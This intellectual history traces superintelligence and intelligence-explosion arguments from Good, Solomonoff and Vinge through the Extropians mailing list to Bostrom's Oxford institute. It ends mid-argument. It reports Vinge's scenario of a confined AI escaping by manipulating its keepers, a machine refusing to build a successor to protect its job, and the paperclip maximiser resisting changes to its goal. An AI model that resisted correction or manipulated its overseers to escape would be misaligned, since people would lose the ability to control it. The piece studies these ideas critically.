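# How arguments about superintelligence spread from Oxford philosophy to the AI communities of the San Francisco Bay Area

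## The intelligence explosion argument and its first statements, 1951–1993

Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher who founded a research institute at Oxford in 2005, defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field" (quoted in Nerlich, 2024). The word dates from 1822 and at first referred to God, according to Nerlich's history of it, *Superintelligence*. For decades the idea that machines might become superintelligent appeared mainly in science fiction and a few speculative papers. Leading AI companies now plan around it, and a common explanation for the change is that the idea spread from Oxford philosophy to technologists in the San Francisco Bay Area.

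Several terms recur in that history. An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which machines design better machines, which design better ones in turn, so that intelligence grows very fast. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, gave the name "singularity" to the point after which greater-than-human intelligence makes the future hard to predict. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and writers call it fast or slow depending on how long it takes. AI alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend.

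The people who took up these ideas belong to overlapping groups. Transhumanists want to use technology to take human bodies, minds and lifespans beyond their present limits. Rationalists are the community that formed around two blogs about clear thinking, Overcoming Bias and LessWrong. Effective altruists use evidence and reasoning to look for ways to do the most good. The AI safety community consists of researchers, funders and organisers who work on severe risks from advanced AI.

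### Turing and von Neumann

The idea appeared in fiction as early as 1935, in John W. Campbell's story *The Machine*, where a machine tasked with building a better machine improves itself faster and faster. The computing pioneer Alan Turing (1951) reached a similar conclusion by a different argument in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC discussion programme in Manchester. He pointed out that thinking machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments, quotes Turing's inference that "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", after which people should expect the machines to take control. In this passage, the machines advance through long life and conversation, and Turing does not mention machines designing their successors. In a 1951 broadcast, which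 *Mocking AI Panic* quotes, he called the prospect "remote" but not "astronomically remote", and thought that if it came at all it would almost certainly come within a thousand years.

Histories of the singularity often begin with the mathematician John von Neumann, though the evidence is thin. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, an obituary by a friend and fellow mathematician, Ulam (1958) recalls a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life could no longer go on in its familiar form. (In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function takes almost every value.) Ulam does not date the conversation, separate von Neumann's words from his own, or mention intelligent machines. The remark supplied the term "singularity", but it contains no forecast and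 no mechanism beyond technological progress in general.

### Good's argument, premise by premise

The mechanism came from Irving John Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes during the Second World War. In a lecture at IBM in December 1958, which the company printed as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good 1959), he imagined somebody building a good enough machine for, say, $100 million and using it to design a better one. At that point, he said, an "explosion" would clearly occur. He expected it to come suddenly, because no mechanical brain would be much use until it was near a "critical size". The transition from having no very good machine to having a great many would therefore be short. He favoured simulating intelligence on ordinary computers because this would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

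The version that later writers quote is Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Its core is three sentences long, and it can be set out as follows:

1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine, meaning one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
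4. Each improvement makes the next at least as easy. **(Good leaves this premise undefended.)**
5. The machines do in fact go on making improvements.
6. Therefore an "intelligence explosion" follows and leaves human intelligence far behind.

Good's conclusion depends on the fourth premise, but he does not state it. He moves straight from "could design even better machines" to the explosion. If the first generation of machines takes a year to design and each later generation takes half as long as the one before, any number of generations fits into two years. But if each generation brings only half the gain of the last, all the later generations together add no more than the first one did, however quickly they arrive. The first three premises are compatible with either pattern. A better machine is a better designer, but the easier improvements have already been made, and the definition of ultraintelligence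 does not determine which of these matters more. Philosophers and economists later expressed this question in growth equations.

Good recognised that progress might stop. *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good 1962) considers a possible "ceiling" that would leave machines "fantastically useful" for storing and finding information but uninspired by gifted human standards. Good thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling exists, and he comes closest to giving a reason in a footnote. Large brains, like large firms, might run into insuperable problems of organisation, which would explain why people are not cleverer. Good preferred the explanation that human heads are already about as large as human bodies can carry, a limit machines would not face. This is a sensible reply to one worry about size, but it does little to show whether the tenth improvement would be as easy to find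 as the first.

In the 1965 paper, Good also guessed at the cost of an ultraintelligent machine. The computing pioneer B. V. Bowden had said on television that nobody needs a machine as intelligent as a man, because it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good answered that if such a machine were possible at all, it seemed "fairly probable" that doubling the spending would produce an ultraintelligent one. He gave no calculation for this estimate, which covers a single step from ordinary human ability to far beyond the cleverest person.

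Good gave the fifth premise slightly more attention. He had read a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. He thought such a refusal would be no great obstacle, since the machine could improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment.

### What quotations of Good leave out

The paper containing Good's famous passage opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." Its section on such machines and their value takes up about four of more than fifty pages, and most of the rest is a theory of the brain. The psychologist Donald Hebb had proposed that a thought corresponds to a "cell assembly", a large group of neurons that fire together. Good added smaller "subassemblies" that stay active afterwards and help to explain memory and meaning. The section on assemblies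 alone runs to twenty pages. Good saw the brain theory as part of the engineering because he expected the first ultraintelligent machine to be a very large artificial neural network that learns from reward and punishment, much as a child does.

Many quotations also stop before the condition at the end of the passage. Good calls the machine the last invention people need make only if it proves "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat points out both omissions in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, and observes that on this account people would not know how to control the machine until it told them. This is circular, because a machine that gives honest instructions for its own control is already largely under control. Good was more direct about what was needed in his 1959 lecture, where he said that the outcome would be either Utopia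 or "the extermination of the human race", and that the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". That is close to what people now call alignment, though Good offered no method for it.

Some accounts report that Good later feared human extinction. The only evidence is a biographical note he wrote in 1998 for an IEEE Computer Society award. Nobody read it out at the ceremony, and Barrat obtained it from Good's longtime assistant, Leslie Pendleton. In the note, Good writes in the third person that he now suspects "survival" in the opening sentence of his 1965 paper should be replaced by "extinction". He adds that international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over, and he calls people "lemmings". The report is credible because the words are Good's own, but they express only a suspicion, in a few lines of a playful note.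 The reversal was also less complete than Barrat suggests. Good had named extermination as a possible outcome forty years earlier, and in 1965 he wrote that the value of an ultraintelligent machine would be enormous "although the sign is uncertain".

His predicted dates also changed. In 1958 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years, give or take a factor of 1.5, which gives a range of about 1972 to 1989. In 1962 he gave the date as 1978. By 1965 he said only that an ultraintelligent machine was more likely than not to be built within the twentieth century.

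The 1965 paper gives an Oxford address because Good then held a research post at Trinity College and another at the Atlas Computer Laboratory in nearby Chilton. The address is weak evidence that the argument began in Oxford philosophy. Good was a statistician, and he had already presented the argument at IBM in New York State. The paper grew out of talks he gave in 1962 and 1963, the first at the University of California, Los Angeles. He left Oxford for Virginia in 1967.

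### Solomonoff's calculation

Twenty years after Good's paper, Ray Solomonoff put numbers on the feedback loop. Solomonoff was an insider. The obituary *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009* lists him among the ten or so people at the 1956 Dartmouth summer meeting that gave artificial intelligence its name. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, imagines a computer science community made up partly of people and partly of machines. Its size is *c*, with the human community counting as 1. One dollar buys an amount *x* of computing power, also 1 at the start, and *R* is the rate of spending on machine researchers. Two equations describe what happens:

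- d*c*/d*t* = *Rx*
- d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *Ac*

The first says that the community grows faster when there is more money or when computing is cheaper. The second says that computing becomes cheaper at a percentage rate proportional to the number of researchers. Solomonoff set *A* at 0.1733, so that the human community alone would double the computing power per dollar every four years, roughly the pace he saw around him. Together the equations give

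d*c*/d*t* = *A*(*c*² − 1)/2 + *R*.

Because of the squared term, once *c* is large, doubling the community makes it grow about four times as fast, instead of twice as fast as in ordinary exponential growth. The solution therefore reaches infinity at a definite date. If *R* is 1, meaning that a year's spending at the starting price would buy machines equal to the whole human community, this takes 4.62 years. With a tenth of that spending it takes 11.11 years, and with a hundredth it takes 21.51 years, less than five times as long as with the full amount.

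To turn this into a forecast, Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the power of one human brain cost $10 million in 1985. Ten thousand such machines would have cost $100 billion then, but $100 million after forty years of falling prices. Spending $10 million a year from that point would lead to the "infinity point" in about eleven more years, around 2036. Software was a separate uncertainty, because he thought a general theory of problem solving, which he saw as the main bottleneck, could take anywhere from one to fifty years to develop.

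The second equation is Good's missing premise in mathematical form. It assumes that doubling the number of researchers always doubles the rate of improvement, and that improvements never get harder to find. Solomonoff recognized this weakness. He wrote that infinities in science usually mean that the equations have broken down, and that for technologies not yet discovered "we only have a faith based on performance of the past". He settled for a growth factor of at least 100 over the eleven years, which would still mean roughly a century of discoveries in one year. He also reported that early attempts at self-improvement had failed. The General Problem Solver, a program by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, had not improved its own methods, and Douglas Lenat's Eurisko had not found good rules of thumb for itself.

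### Vinge's singularity

Vinge taught mathematics at San Diego State University. According to his *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he first wrote about the singularity in print in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. He discussed it more fully in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium. He wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and based this largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware.

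Vinge took the idea of a runaway process from Good and added other ways it could start. Besides intelligent computers, he listed large networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He thought amplifying human intelligence was probably an easier route than building intelligent computers. He had hoped it would also be safer, but by the end of the paper he was no longer confident that it would be. He also made unpredictability central to the argument, saying that people have no models that would hold once something more intelligent is driving events, just as an animal could not foresee human history.

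Vinge also argued that nobody could stop or contain the process. He thought every advance in automation brings such an economic or military advantage that a law against it would only ensure that somebody else got there first. The engineer Eric Drexler had suggested confining superhuman machines and examining their results before using them. Vinge asked readers to imagine themselves locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. One week for the masters would be some 19,000 years for the prisoner, who would surely find some "helpful advice" that happened to lead to freedom. Building rules into the machine's mind would also fail, because rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less capable than its unrestricted commercial rivals. Vinge considered physical extinction one possible result, and perhaps not the most frightening.

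These are arguments by analogy, and the prison case assumes a captive that wants to escape, a desire its designer would try to prevent. But Vinge did say that if his forecast failed, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because people could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing hardware. In that case, the fourth premise would be false.

### Why so few researchers took it up

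Few people spent time on what would happen after a machine equalled a human mind, partly because most scientists doubted that one could. Turing began his 1951 radio talk *Can Digital Computers Think?* by admitting that most scientists probably considered the phrase "mechanical brains" a newspaper stunt. Good recalled that a majority had denied that intelligent machinery was feasible, and that speakers at computing symposia liked to repeat that a computer does only what it is programmed to do. Philosophers were still arguing over the point decades later. Vinge cites two critics, John Searle, who argued that manipulating symbols does not amount to understanding, and the physicist Roger Penrose, who argued that minds do more than compute.

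Incentives within AI favored other work. Solomonoff complained that too few people worked on general theories of intelligence, and that the commercial success of expert systems had drawn bright graduate students into industry. These programs encoded specialists' knowledge of one narrow field, and nothing about them suggested a machine redesigning itself. Still, Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, warned in 1984 about programs that make themselves more powerful, and even the AI critic Jack Schwartz accepted in 1987 that early successes could lead quickly to superintelligence.

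Solomonoff and Good were explaining why others did not share their interest, so their accounts may be biased in favour of the idea. A less favourable explanation is that researchers had little to work on. Burden et al. (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, describe the early writing as speculation that lacked both the formal framework and the observations such large claims would need. They find astronomer Martin Rees's scepticism perfectly reasonable; he placed Vinge at or beyond "the visionary fringe". Solomonoff's equations are a partial exception, but they rested on guesses that nobody could test at the time.

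The idea attracted more discussion outside the universities. Good advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey*, according to History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*. In December 1968, Playboy published *The Mind of the Machine*, an essay on thinking machines. The economist Robin Hanson gathered critical comments on Vinge's essay in 1998, and an open discussion followed on a transhumanist mailing list.

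## The Extropians mailing list debates superintelligence, 1996–2000

The mailing list where people argued over Vinge's essay belonged to the Extropians, a transhumanist group that the British philosopher Max More founded in California. More studied philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford from 1984 to 1987, then moved to Los Angeles for a doctorate at the University of Southern California. His ideas, however, did not come from Oxford. *The Tomorrow People* (McClellan, 1995), an Observer cover story, traces them to comic books, science fiction and libertarian economics, which he discovered before university. As a student he became the first person in Europe to sign up with Alcor, an American company that freezes people after death in the hope of reviving them, but he still found few people willing to discuss such things. He met Tom Morrow in Los Angeles, and they worked out the Extropian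 philosophy there together.

The group's name comes from "extropy", meant as the opposite of entropy. Its members wanted to live indefinitely, raise their own intelligence and do without most government, and More proposed private ownership of the oceans and the air. According to *Extropy Institute information* (More, 1997), the magazine Extropy first appeared in 1988 and the mailing list began in 1991. Local lists for the Bay Area, Los Angeles and the East Coast came later. In 1995 McClellan counted about 360 paying members and another 500 people reading the list. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, a searchable edition of the archive, holds 256,000 messages from twenty years. The web archive starts in July 1996, when the list moved to a new server, so the list's first five years are harder to trace.

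Five members matter most for what came later. Bostrom was then a philosophy student in London. Eliezer Yudkowsky was a self-taught American teenager who later co-founded the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that eventually moved to the Bay Area. Hanson, whom McClellan placed first among the group's thinkers, was an economist at Berkeley by 1998 and later started the blog Overcoming Bias. Anders Sandberg, a Swedish neuroscientist, later joined Bostrom's institute at Oxford. Hal Finney was a programmer, and *a double feature on the extropians*, a later account of the group, names him among the likely inventors of Bitcoin.

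### Yudkowsky's case for haste

On 18 November 1996 Yudkowsky, then 17, announced two new web pages in *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law* (Yudkowsky, 1996). He described the first as an attempt to "forcibly drive home the utter incomprehensibility" of smarter-than-human minds. It also offered an "Interim Meaning of Life", which was to "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

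Yudkowsky spelled out his reasoning two years later. He argued that nobody knows what is ultimately good, but a superintelligence would be better at finding out and better able to act on the answer. Until then, the most sensible goal was to create more intelligence. His argument depends on morality being discoverable, like a fact of physics, and on a superintelligence caring about morality once it discovers it. Yudkowsky admitted that the first assumption might be false, in which case his advice could be suicidal.

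"Staring into the Singularity" also contained a numerical argument. Human engineers double the speed of computers about every two years. If computers as capable as people took over the engineering, they would need two years for the first doubling. They would then think twice as fast and need only one year for the next, then six months, then three months. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four years, at which point computing power would become infinite. The result depends on the assumption, also made in Solomonoff's equations, that every doubling takes the same amount of thought.

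That same month, Yudkowsky proposed a standard letter or pamphlet to introduce newcomers to the singularity. He expected the idea to spread faster than Extropian culture because it was "smaller, slimmer, less vulnerable, easier to remember and easier to grasp". His working title was "History Ends In 2025, If We're Smart Enough". He included the date to make the matter urgent and the condition to distinguish the idea from religious prophecy and environmental doom.

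Finney (1996), in *Re: Extropian Form Letter*, quoted this plan and answered it point by point. He found the outline a plausible "big picture" of human history but doubted the timetable, because AI researchers had been predicting breakthroughs since the 1950s with almost nothing to show for it, and copying a human mind into a computer would take advances in a great many areas. He also pointed out that engineers already used fast computers to design faster ones, and that this feedback loop had produced steady exponential growth rather than an explosion. If everybody thought ten times as fast, he added, progress would be ten times faster by the clock but would seem no faster to them.

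### Bostrom's estimate of the hardware

The most careful forecast to come out of this circle was Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), a paper first written in 1997, which outlined a case for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century. The copy on his website carries an Oxford affiliation, but he was not working there at the time. In August 1998 he posted a short introduction to the subject, *FAQ: superintelligence* (Bostrom 1998), to the list and signed it from the London School of Economics. He thanked Finney, Hanson, Sandberg and two others for especially helpful suggestions on the paper, and all five names appear on the invitation list for the 1998 debate.

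Bostrom began with the computing power of the brain. He took it to have about 10¹¹ neurons, each with about 5,000 synapses (the junctions through which neurons signal to each other). Each synapse carries about 100 signals a second, and each signal contains perhaps 5 bits. Multiplying these gives

10¹¹ × 5,000 × 100 × 5 = 2.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second.

He rounded this to 10¹⁷ and treated it as close to an upper limit, because large groups of neurons often fire together and carry the same information. He took a lower figure from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who had based it on the retina. The retina detects edges in an image, which computers could already do. Moravec calculated how much computing replaces each retinal neuron and scaled the result up to the whole brain, which gave 10¹⁴ operations per second, or about 1,000 for each neuron. This assumes that the rest of the brain is no more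 efficient than the retina.

The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second. Dividing a target speed by that figure and taking the base-2 logarithm gives the number of doublings needed to reach the target. Bostrom used two doubling times, 12 and 18 months, because recent data on chips gave some support to both.

| Estimate of the brain's power | Doublings needed | Date if speed doubles every 12 months | Date if speed doubles every 18 months |
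|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ (Moravec) | 6.1 | 2004 | 2007 |
| 2.5 × 10¹⁷ (counting synapses) | 17.3 | 2015 | 2024 |

Bostrom's own ranges are 2004 to 2008 and 2015 to 2024. His 2008 is about a year later than the calculation gives, and his 2015 and 2024 come from using the unrounded 2.5 × 10¹⁷. He added that AI researchers might wait up to another ten years for such machines, since governments and large laboratories would have them first.

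Bostrom dealt with the machine's software separately from this arithmetic, and much more loosely. He proposed copying the brain's basic principles, which would require its learning rules, a suitable starting structure and plenty of sensory input. The main evidence that this might be manageable was the flexibility of the cortex. When experimenters rerouted visual signals into the auditory cortex of newborn ferrets, it became sensitive to visual features. Bostrom inferred that the cortex develops its abilities mostly through a few general learning rules, with little detailed wiring from the genes. He offered "a wild guess" that neuroscientists would know enough in about fifteen years, or by 2012.

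In a 2005 postscript, Bostrom reported that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, more than Moravec's figure and within the forecast period, but that there had been no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. The hardware forecast had held up, but it was little help in predicting when intelligent machines would arrive. Bostrom also misjudged backpropagation, which trains a neural network by tracing its errors back through the connections. He thought it did not scale well beyond a few thousand neurons, but developers now use it to train the largest AI models. In 2008 he added that he had meant to present one side of the case, and that he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 below 50%.

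To argue that human-level AI would lead to superintelligence, Bostrom repeated Good's feedback loop and added two arguments that do not depend on it. Even if nobody improved the software, an AI would think twice as fast on chips that were twice as fast. Once one AI had mastered a field, others could copy what it had learned without repeating the training. The first argument supports only what he called weak superintelligence, a mind like a human one but faster. In the August introduction he contrasted this with strong superintelligence, which is better in kind, and remarked that no amount of speed would make a dog's brain equivalent to a human one. A forecast based on processor speed can therefore predict weak superintelligence at most, and predicting the strong kind still requires something like Good's undefended premise.

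Bostrom was also less eager than Yudkowsky. Like Vinge, he thought competition would probably bring about superintelligence even if nobody could guarantee its safety. He thought the main question was how to make superintelligence likely to benefit people, and he wanted philosophers, economists, politicians and military strategists to work on that question before it was built.

### The 1998 debate about speed

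By 1998 people had had thousands of conversations about the singularity, but Hanson thought hardly any had stayed on one point long enough to test it. He invited 34 people, including Good, Minsky, Moravec, Drexler and the physicist Freeman Dyson, to comment on Vinge's version of the idea, as he explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Thirteen people sent comments, including Bostrom, More, Sandberg, Yudkowsky and Hanson himself, but Good did not. Vinge replied to each, and an open discussion ran on the Extropians list from 6 to 20 September.

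Vinge reduced his position to two claims. Superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for another few years, and the progress that followed would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. Neither claim specified how fast the transition would be, but he expected it to be very fast. He argued by analogy that people can test solutions in their heads thousands of times faster than natural selection can test them on living creatures, and that computers would run such tests faster still. He hoped to be wrong, because a slow transition would be "ever so much safer". He most feared an arms race in which two countries, each sure that the first to build a superintelligence would win for good, took larger and larger risks as the end approached.

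Hanson (1998), in *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims*, treated the whole dispute as one about speed. He wrote that most thoughtful people would accept superhuman machines and an unimaginable world at some point in the next billion years. Vinge's claim was radical because he expected the same change to take only a few years. If the claim was that faster processors bring faster progress, Hanson saw two problems. First, progress had sped up enormously over the past hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed. Second, computers had become vastly faster over the past century while economic growth had hardly changed. Finney replied that computers still did too small a share of the world's thinking to make a difference, but would do most of it within a few decades. Hanson answered that even then the economy might double only every two years, perhaps still too slow for Vinge's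 scenario.

Others had different reasons to doubt that AI would improve so quickly. Max More, the list's founder, was sure that people would build human-level AI, but he saw no reason to expect it to redesign itself quickly. He argued that human researchers already have human-level intelligence and have not worked out how to raise it. A superintelligence would also need money, experiments and the cooperation of slower people and organisations, so More expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". Anders Sandberg doubted that a small group could leave everyone else behind, because it would lack specialists in all the fields it needed.

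Vinge thought that if the singularity never happened, the most likely reason would be bad software. He described a hypothetical "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the maximum ability of a software system grows only with the logarithm of its hardware's power. Each doubling of hardware power would then add a fixed amount of ability, so exponential growth in hardware would produce only steady growth in ability. Vinge did not claim that the law was true, but he suggested watching how software was made. If programmers went on designing every step of their systems, the law might hold. If the most powerful systems came from less predictable methods that resembled biology, the singularity was probably coming. Today's neural networks, which learn from examples and often surprise their makers, look much more like the second case.

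### Hanson presses Yudkowsky for an argument

Yudkowsky believed that a "seed AI", a program able to improve its own design, would advance in sudden leaps separated by bottlenecks. He argued that AI research had advanced the same way, with "a few big wins in a vast wasteland of useless failures". Hanson (1998), in *Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, argued that if half a dozen insights accounted for most of AI, they should fit on one short page, and anybody who understood the page should be able to program AI nearly as well as an expert. Since nobody can do that, he concluded, progress must rest on many small insights that take years to learn. Yudkowsky had counted Eurisko, Lenat's self-improving program, among the big wins, but Hanson pointed out that Lenat himself had concluded from it that researchers had already found most of the big wins.

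Another member, John Clark, then asked what would happen if small insights began to arrive at an astronomically higher rate. Hanson replied on 11 September that he would first need to hear why that would happen. Yudkowsky, who wrote next, thought that comparing analogies would never settle the question and that people could usefully argue only about a specific AI design.

Six days later Hanson asked Yudkowsky directly for the best argument for explosive growth, and which processes he would accept as evidence about it, suggesting biological evolution, economic growth, the growth of cities, scientific progress and several others. "None, of course," Yudkowsky answered, because he had written a design for a transhuman AI and had no need of analogies. He hypothesized that minds about five times as intelligent as humans would very quickly develop nanotechnology, the construction of machines atom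 by atom, and from there reach billions of times human intelligence. He listed the assumptions this conclusion needs, including the existence of some technology that can produce huge amounts of computing power "in a short time". He wrote that the reasons for thinking this probable were accessible only to people with technical knowledge.

Hanson replied that he had enough technical background to follow whatever reasons Yudkowsky might offer. He asked Yudkowsky to make "rapidly" and "short time" precise, and to explain why, if so many experts believed in explosive growth, he could find no published analysis supporting it. The closest he had found was the series of shrinking doubling times in "Staring into the Singularity". Hanson objected that the series implied that more researchers should mean proportionally faster doubling, yet decades of growth in the number of chip designers had brought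 no such speed-up. Yudkowsky conceded that he had meant the series as an illustration and that it did not describe a plausible course of events. He appealed instead to his own expertise, saying that with hardware as powerful as a brain and a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, he thought he could produce a transhuman AI within five years.

Hanson was right that Yudkowsky had listed ingredients without giving a rate. But Yudkowsky had a point about the analogies, since no person or city has been able to rewrite the machinery it thinks with, and their histories may be a poor guide to something that can. Hanson based his own forecast on economics. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), he concluded from historical trends that the world economy might switch to a much faster mode of growth in about a century and a half. The two debated the subject again in 2008, at much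 greater length.

### Bostrom and Yudkowsky on the values of machines

Bostrom and Yudkowsky disagreed about what goals a superintelligence would have. In his comment on Vinge, Bostrom imagined one whose sole purpose was to turn the matter of the universe into as many park benches as possible. He argued that nothing about high intelligence ruled this out, although it was hard to see why anybody would build such a thing. This is an early form of the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Bostrom concluded that the makers' choice of values might determine what the future looked like.

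Yudkowsky's view was nearly the reverse. He thought giving an AI any fixed goal, even serving people, was dangerous because the machine might come to attach new meanings to the words. He expected a machine that reasoned without such a goal to find out what was right and do it. In December 1998 Bostrom argued that if it is morally better for people alive at the time of the singularity to survive, this should affect when and how hard to push for the singularity. Yudkowsky answered that superintelligences would be bound by the same moral reasoning, and that if they were not, "we have a REAL problem". He saw no way to find out except by trying. Bostrom replied, in the exchange that Yudkowsky (1998) quotes, that some very intelligent people are also very wicked, and that he did not see why this should become impossible above some threshold. The next day Bostrom agreed that a superintelligence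 could work out what people mean by "good", but he concluded that its makers should build a moral system into it, because understanding a moral system is different from following it.

By March 1999 they had reached the central point of their dispute. In *Re: Posthuman mind control*, Bostrom (1999) argued that a rational agent changes its lesser values in light of its fundamental ones, and so has no reason to change the fundamental ones deliberately. Yudkowsky objected that people do so whenever they change religion. When Bostrom replied that a value may be less fundamental than its owner believes, Yudkowsky asked whether "fundamental" simply meant "whatever values don't change". The question was fair for human beings, whose values form no neat hierarchy, but it gave less support to Yudkowsky's own position, because a machine whose values can drift will not necessarily drift towards good ones.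 He later abandoned that position and became one of the best-known advocates of Bostrom's view.

### From discussion to recruitment

Some members had grown tired of talk. During the 1998 debate one subscriber, den Otter, urged the others to become rich and set up a research centre for superintelligence, and Mitchell Porter created a separate list on the subject. Yudkowsky's Singularitarian list opened on 11 April 1999 for people who wanted to bring about the singularity as fast as possible. In *LIST: Singularitarians*, Yudkowsky (1999) called the Extropians list the parent of the new one and repeated three complaints about it: too little discussion of what to do now, too many poor posts, and nobody with the resources to do anything.

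Yudkowsky approved each member himself. The movement had plenty of intelligent people but too little money, so he would relax his standards to admit "any random millionaire" who might be interested. He hoped that enthusiasts would learn practical sense from "Internet tycoons", who would pick up some dedication in return. The first permitted topic was how to popularise the singularity, including data on how people reacted to it. He excluded ethics and whether a given future was desirable, and sent anyone who wanted to discuss them back to the Extropians. This kept the new list practical and excluded the objections that Bostrom had been making for months.

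In 2000 Yudkowsky started another list, SL4, short for "shock level four", his label for the most startling ideas about the future. In *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, Yudkowsky (2002) described it as a "topic focus" list, as opposed to a "free speech" one, where members preferred advanced questions to repeated arguments over the basics. SL4 kept its ties to the Extropians and held its first live chat on a server lent by the Extropy Institute. In May 2004 its subscribers received *The SIAI Voice* (2004), the first bulletin of Yudkowsky's nonprofit, the Singularity Institute. It included a statement on the singularity by Sandberg. Bostrom founded his institute at Oxford the following year.

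## The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, 2005–2024

When Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute in 2005, he had already written academic papers on much of what the Extropians argued about. In three of those papers, from 2002 and 2003, he set out what became the institute's main subject and argued that it should take priority over almost everything else.

### Existential risk

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) classified dangers by how many people they affect and how badly. A car theft harms one person, who recovers, while a genocide destroys a people but leaves the rest of humanity alive. An existential risk threatens everyone with an outcome that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

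Under the second half of that definition, Bostrom also counted it as an existential disaster if human life continued but never developed into "posthumanity", for instance because technology stopped advancing for good. Someone who does not share the transhumanist hope for a posthuman future could agree with him about extinction but deny that a permanent halt would be a comparable catastrophe.

Bostrom thought these risks needed separate study because people usually learn to manage danger by trial and error, which doesn't work when the first error leaves no chance to try again. Reducing such a risk also benefits every country and all later generations, whoever pays for it, so each country has a reason to leave the work to others. He ranked the ways humanity might suddenly go extinct roughly by probability, and "badly programmed superintelligence" came fourth, after the deliberate misuse of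 nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a computer simulation that humanity might unknowingly be living in. In his example, people ask a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the whole solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. He thought it would be misguided to put the total chance of an existential disaster below 25%, but he called this his subjective opinion and gave no date.

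Bostrom first presented *Existential Risks* in Palo Alto in April 2001, at a meeting of the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that Drexler had co-founded to promote nanotechnology. In *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, Bostrom asked Foresight's readers for comments on a longer version, and on 12 May Bostrom (2001) sent the draft to the Extropians list. He thanked Hanson and Brian Atkins, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, for their comments. The copy on his website gives an Oxford affiliation, but according to Oxford's archive entry for the paper, he was working at Yale when it came out. The paper's ideas therefore did not simply travel from Oxford to California.

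### The paperclip example

In 1998 Bostrom imagined a superintelligence whose only goal was park benches. His 2003 paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the better-known version, a superintelligence whose sole goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. If well-meaning programmers gave it that goal by mistake, it would turn first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories, and resist any attempt to change its goal.

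The resistance follows from the argument Bostrom had put to Yudkowsky in 1999 that an agent judges every option, including changing its top goal, by the top goal it currently has. By the same reasoning, a superintelligence that starts out friendly can be relied on to stay friendly, so the choice of its first goal is extremely important. Bostrom now added that people often have no identifiable top goal, and he limited the argument to a machine with "a definite, declarative goal-structure". He recommended building superintelligence that way. Today's neural networks learn from examples and contain no explicit statement of their goals, so the argument applies to them less directly.

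Bostrom ends the paper by advising people to build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible", which may surprise readers who know him for his warnings. He thought this would minimize the overall risk, because somebody would probably build superintelligence eventually, and it could then protect people from other dangers, such as nanotechnology. Suppose, for illustration, that each technology carries a 20% risk of catastrophe. If nanotechnology comes first, people must survive both risks, so their chance is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. If superintelligence comes first and removes the danger from nanotechnology, their chance is 80%. But if hurrying raises the risk from superintelligence to 36%, the advantage disappears. The advice therefore depends on how much danger haste would add, which Bostrom did not estimate.

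### From a vast future to reducing risk

*Astronomical Waste* (2003) contains the argument that later did most to make existential risk a moral priority. Bostrom argued that a spacefaring civilisation could support enormous numbers of worthwhile lives with resources that nobody is using, such as the energy of stars that shine on empty space. In *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, a book about people who work on catastrophic risks, Ough (2025) quotes an estimate Bostrom cited that each century of delay in settling our supercluster of galaxies means the loss of at least 10⁴⁶ potential lives.

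This looks like an argument for developing technology as fast as possible, as the young Yudkowsky had urged. Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion. Suppose the resources last *T* years and produce value at a steady rate, adding up to *V*. A delay of *d* years then loses *Vd*/*T*. Cutting the probability of an existential disaster by *p* gains *pV* in expectation, meaning the average over the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Reducing the risk is therefore worth the delay whenever

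*p* > *d*/*T*.

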